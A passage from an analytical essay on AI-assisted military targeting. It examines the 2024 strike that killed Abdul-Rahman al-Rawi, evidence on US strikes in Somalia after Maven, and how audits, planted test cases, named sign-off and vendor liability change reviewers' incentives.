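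### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Incentives also depend on whether anyone can trace an error to its source. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing beside the car.

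Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. Two years later, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) reports that a Central Command spokesperson first said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of AI anywhere in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

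The two answers are less contradictory than they seem, because an inquiry that never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and writes that none so far has examined the technology behind the choice of target. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, takes the answer to imply that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but a spokesperson's ignorance does not prove that no record exists, and somebody with access to Maven might still be able to find one.

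The case does not show that AI made a mistake. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and Maven's assessment of the car may have been correct. Central Command also found no errors in its vetting or in its estimate of harm to civilians. If those findings are correct, the staff followed every procedure and a civilian still died, which can happen without carelessness or faulty software.

His status is not completely certain either. Most sources describe him as a civilian, but one listed him among a militia's "martyrs", so Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* counts him only in its maximum estimate. The Pentagon accepted in 2025 that it had killed a civilian.

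His family received a two-line letter of condolence. His brother says the US military paid them no compensation. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing their house. The family bore almost all of the loss, and no one in the American targeting process is publicly known to have borne any of it.

If the military cannot identify which strikes AI assisted, it cannot work out how often the software is wrong in use. Reviewers then have to guess p, and they have no record of failures for which to hold the vendor accountable.

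### Do cheaper assessments lead to more strikes?

If software makes target assessments cheaper, armed forces may carry out more strikes, and total harm can rise even if the assessments become more accurate. For example, 100 strikes with an error rate of 4% produce four mistakes, while 300 strikes at 2% produce six.

Namir Shabibi's November 2026 study of Somalia, which Airwars and The Intercept published together, is the nearest thing to a test. Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after it. Bot Mutiny, which summarises the study, gives these figures:

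| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death count more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

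The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be partly chance. The published fractions are consistent with 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, a gap of six percentage points with a margin of error of about eleven.

The count has other limits. Airwars draws on military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents, according to The Intercept (2020). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. *Back Again* (2023), a paper hosted by the UCLA law school, found 329 likely US airstrikes in Airwars' data, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. Airwars' main page lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The study's four years alone add up to at least 104, so the study seems to include less certain strikes as well.

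The change in American rules is a stronger reason to doubt that Maven was to blame. In spring 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The study itself lists these changes, along with greater use of private contractors.

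The timing suggests that the rules mattered more at first. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 after the declaration. AFRICOM counted 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Both counts average just under four a month, so the pace had already risen before Maven arrived. It rose again in early 2019, to 28 strikes by mid-March, and Maven could have contributed to that. At the time, AFRICOM attributed the increase to Somali forces becoming better at gathering information and developing targets.

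Some of the harm that critics attribute to the looser rules happened before Maven. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty's report blamed the broader mandate for a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland. The War Horse, a news site about the US military, notes that the Obama administration had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016, before Trump took office.

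Manson says analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the early software, which is another reason to doubt that it caused much of the rise. Later figures also suggest that presidents affect the number of strikes more than software does. Long War Journal counts 48 strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's presidency and at least 207 between January 2025 and July 2026. Maven was spreading through the US military in both periods.

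Palantir replied to the study with general claims about deterrence and precision, and Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon. AFRICOM had denied Amnesty's earlier findings, saying that civilian casualties were unlikely in four of the five incidents, based on intelligence it could not disclose, and that it had not carried out the fifth strike (Stars and Stripes, 2019).

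The study therefore gives little support to the claim that Maven increased harm in Somalia. It is more useful against the claim that Maven reduced harm, because it found no sign that AI made targeting there more accurate or less harmful. It also includes a detail directly relevant to moral hazard, Manson's statement that the Pentagon tried early Maven in Somalia partly because "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" as in better-known wars. She must have meant the risks to the Americans, since the risks to Somali farmers were as high as anywhere.

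### Do people still carry the blame?

An officer might reply that armies solved this problem long ago by making commanders answer for everything their units do, and that blaming the software has never been a defence. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

The principle is sound, but honest mistakes are usually not crimes, and commanders often face no consequences for them. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, it disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none. Rainforest Journalism Fund quotes a participant in an operation against al-Shabaab who knew it had killed civilians and expected to face an investigation. "Nothing came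 of it," he said. The same article cites a 2020 study that found most civilian casualty incidents since 2001 had gone uninvestigated.

In the formula, s is roughly the chance of facing consequences multiplied by their severity. Suppose a commander bears the whole loss if someone investigates an error and none of it otherwise, and investigations follow one error in twenty. Then s and the commander's effort are both 0.05. Conscience can raise the figure a good deal, but an army should not have to rely on it.

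A better reply is that software makes care easier to see. Nobody could know how closely an officer had read a paper file, but a digital system can record which images a reviewer opened and for how long. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that any signal carrying information about effort is worth using in a contract. Such records would also protect a careful operator from being blamed for the system's errors, because they would show that the operator had looked for evidence and found none. But a reviewer who knows about the record can open three images without looking at them. The al-Rawi case also suggests that, at least in 2024, either the military did not keep such records or the people answering questions did not consult them.

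Too much blame can also do harm. Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests their patients don't need. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that American states that limited doctors' liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without a substantial effect on deaths. An approver who faces punishment for every wrong strike, but none for letting a rocket launcher escape, may refuse strikes that would have saved lives. People who fear punishment also hide their mistakes, so American aviation has let pilots report errors confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties.

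Given the record of Kabul and Kunduz, American commanders seem unlikely to fear punishment too much. Junior operators are more likely to do so, because an army can punish them more easily than it can change a database.

### Changing the incentives

Each remedy changes a different term of the formula. In the table, 5% of assessments are wrong, L is 100, k is 5, and the reviewer starts with a share of 0.3.

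| Change | Effort | Cases that pass with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 3.5% |
| Audit doubles the reviewer's share to 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0% |
| Test errors double the number of errors to find | 0.6 | 2.0% |
| Named sign-off raises the share to 1 | 1 | 0% |
| The same sign-off, but checking is ten times harder | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Vendor halves the error probability | 0.15 | 2.1% |
| Better display makes checking half as hard | 0.6 | 2.0% |

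**Audit** raises s by making errors more likely to be discovered, and it gives reviewers a true figure for p. The auditors have to be independent, because a headquarters that investigates itself also has an incentive to find nothing. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to go beyond internal record keeping and document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review.

Mixing test cases with known errors into the daily work measures how many errors reviewers catch. It also raises the number they can expect to find, which makes it the most direct way to counter rational inattention. In the earlier case of software that is wrong 1% of the time, planting errors in another 4% of cases would bring a fully responsible reviewer's effort back up from 0.2 to 1. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise the tests and missing one has the same consequences for them as missing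 a real error.

Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. People overlook rare objects even when they are trying to find them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

**Named sign-off** makes one person answerable for the check. Some evidence that this works comes from a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But if the person signing has only a brief and thirty seconds, the signature mainly determines who is blamed. Three tests proposed in Small Wars Journal would help: whether the operator can explain why the system recommended the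 target, has a realistic amount of time to assess it, and is free to refuse. An armed force could require all three before asking anyone to sign.

Vendor liability gives the company a reason to reduce p. The table shows that reviewers relax when the software improves, so halving the errors in the assessments cuts the errors that get through by only about 40%. Lawsuits are unlikely to impose this liability, given how American courts have treated claims over combat. The Pentagon could instead write penalties into its contracts for faults that the vendor controls, such as failing to show the date of a source. A vendor facing penalties may conceal faults, so the contract should also reward early warnings. There is a precedent in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that protects military suppliers from some claims only if they have told the government about dangers they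 knew of.

Making checks easier has the best balance of benefits and risks, because it leads operators to check more without threatening anyone. A display that shows the source and date of each claim makes checking easier. So does a colleague whose job is to know where civilians are, which is another argument against the 2025 cuts.

Most of these measures put pressure on people below the leaders who set the pace of a campaign. In an opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause would slow the campaign, so the commanders and politicians who had wanted it to go faster would bear some of the consequences of a mistake. An army under attack could not always stop safely, so any such rule would need an exception for urgent defence. Leaders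 would be tempted to use that exception often, so someone outside the chain of command would have to review each use.
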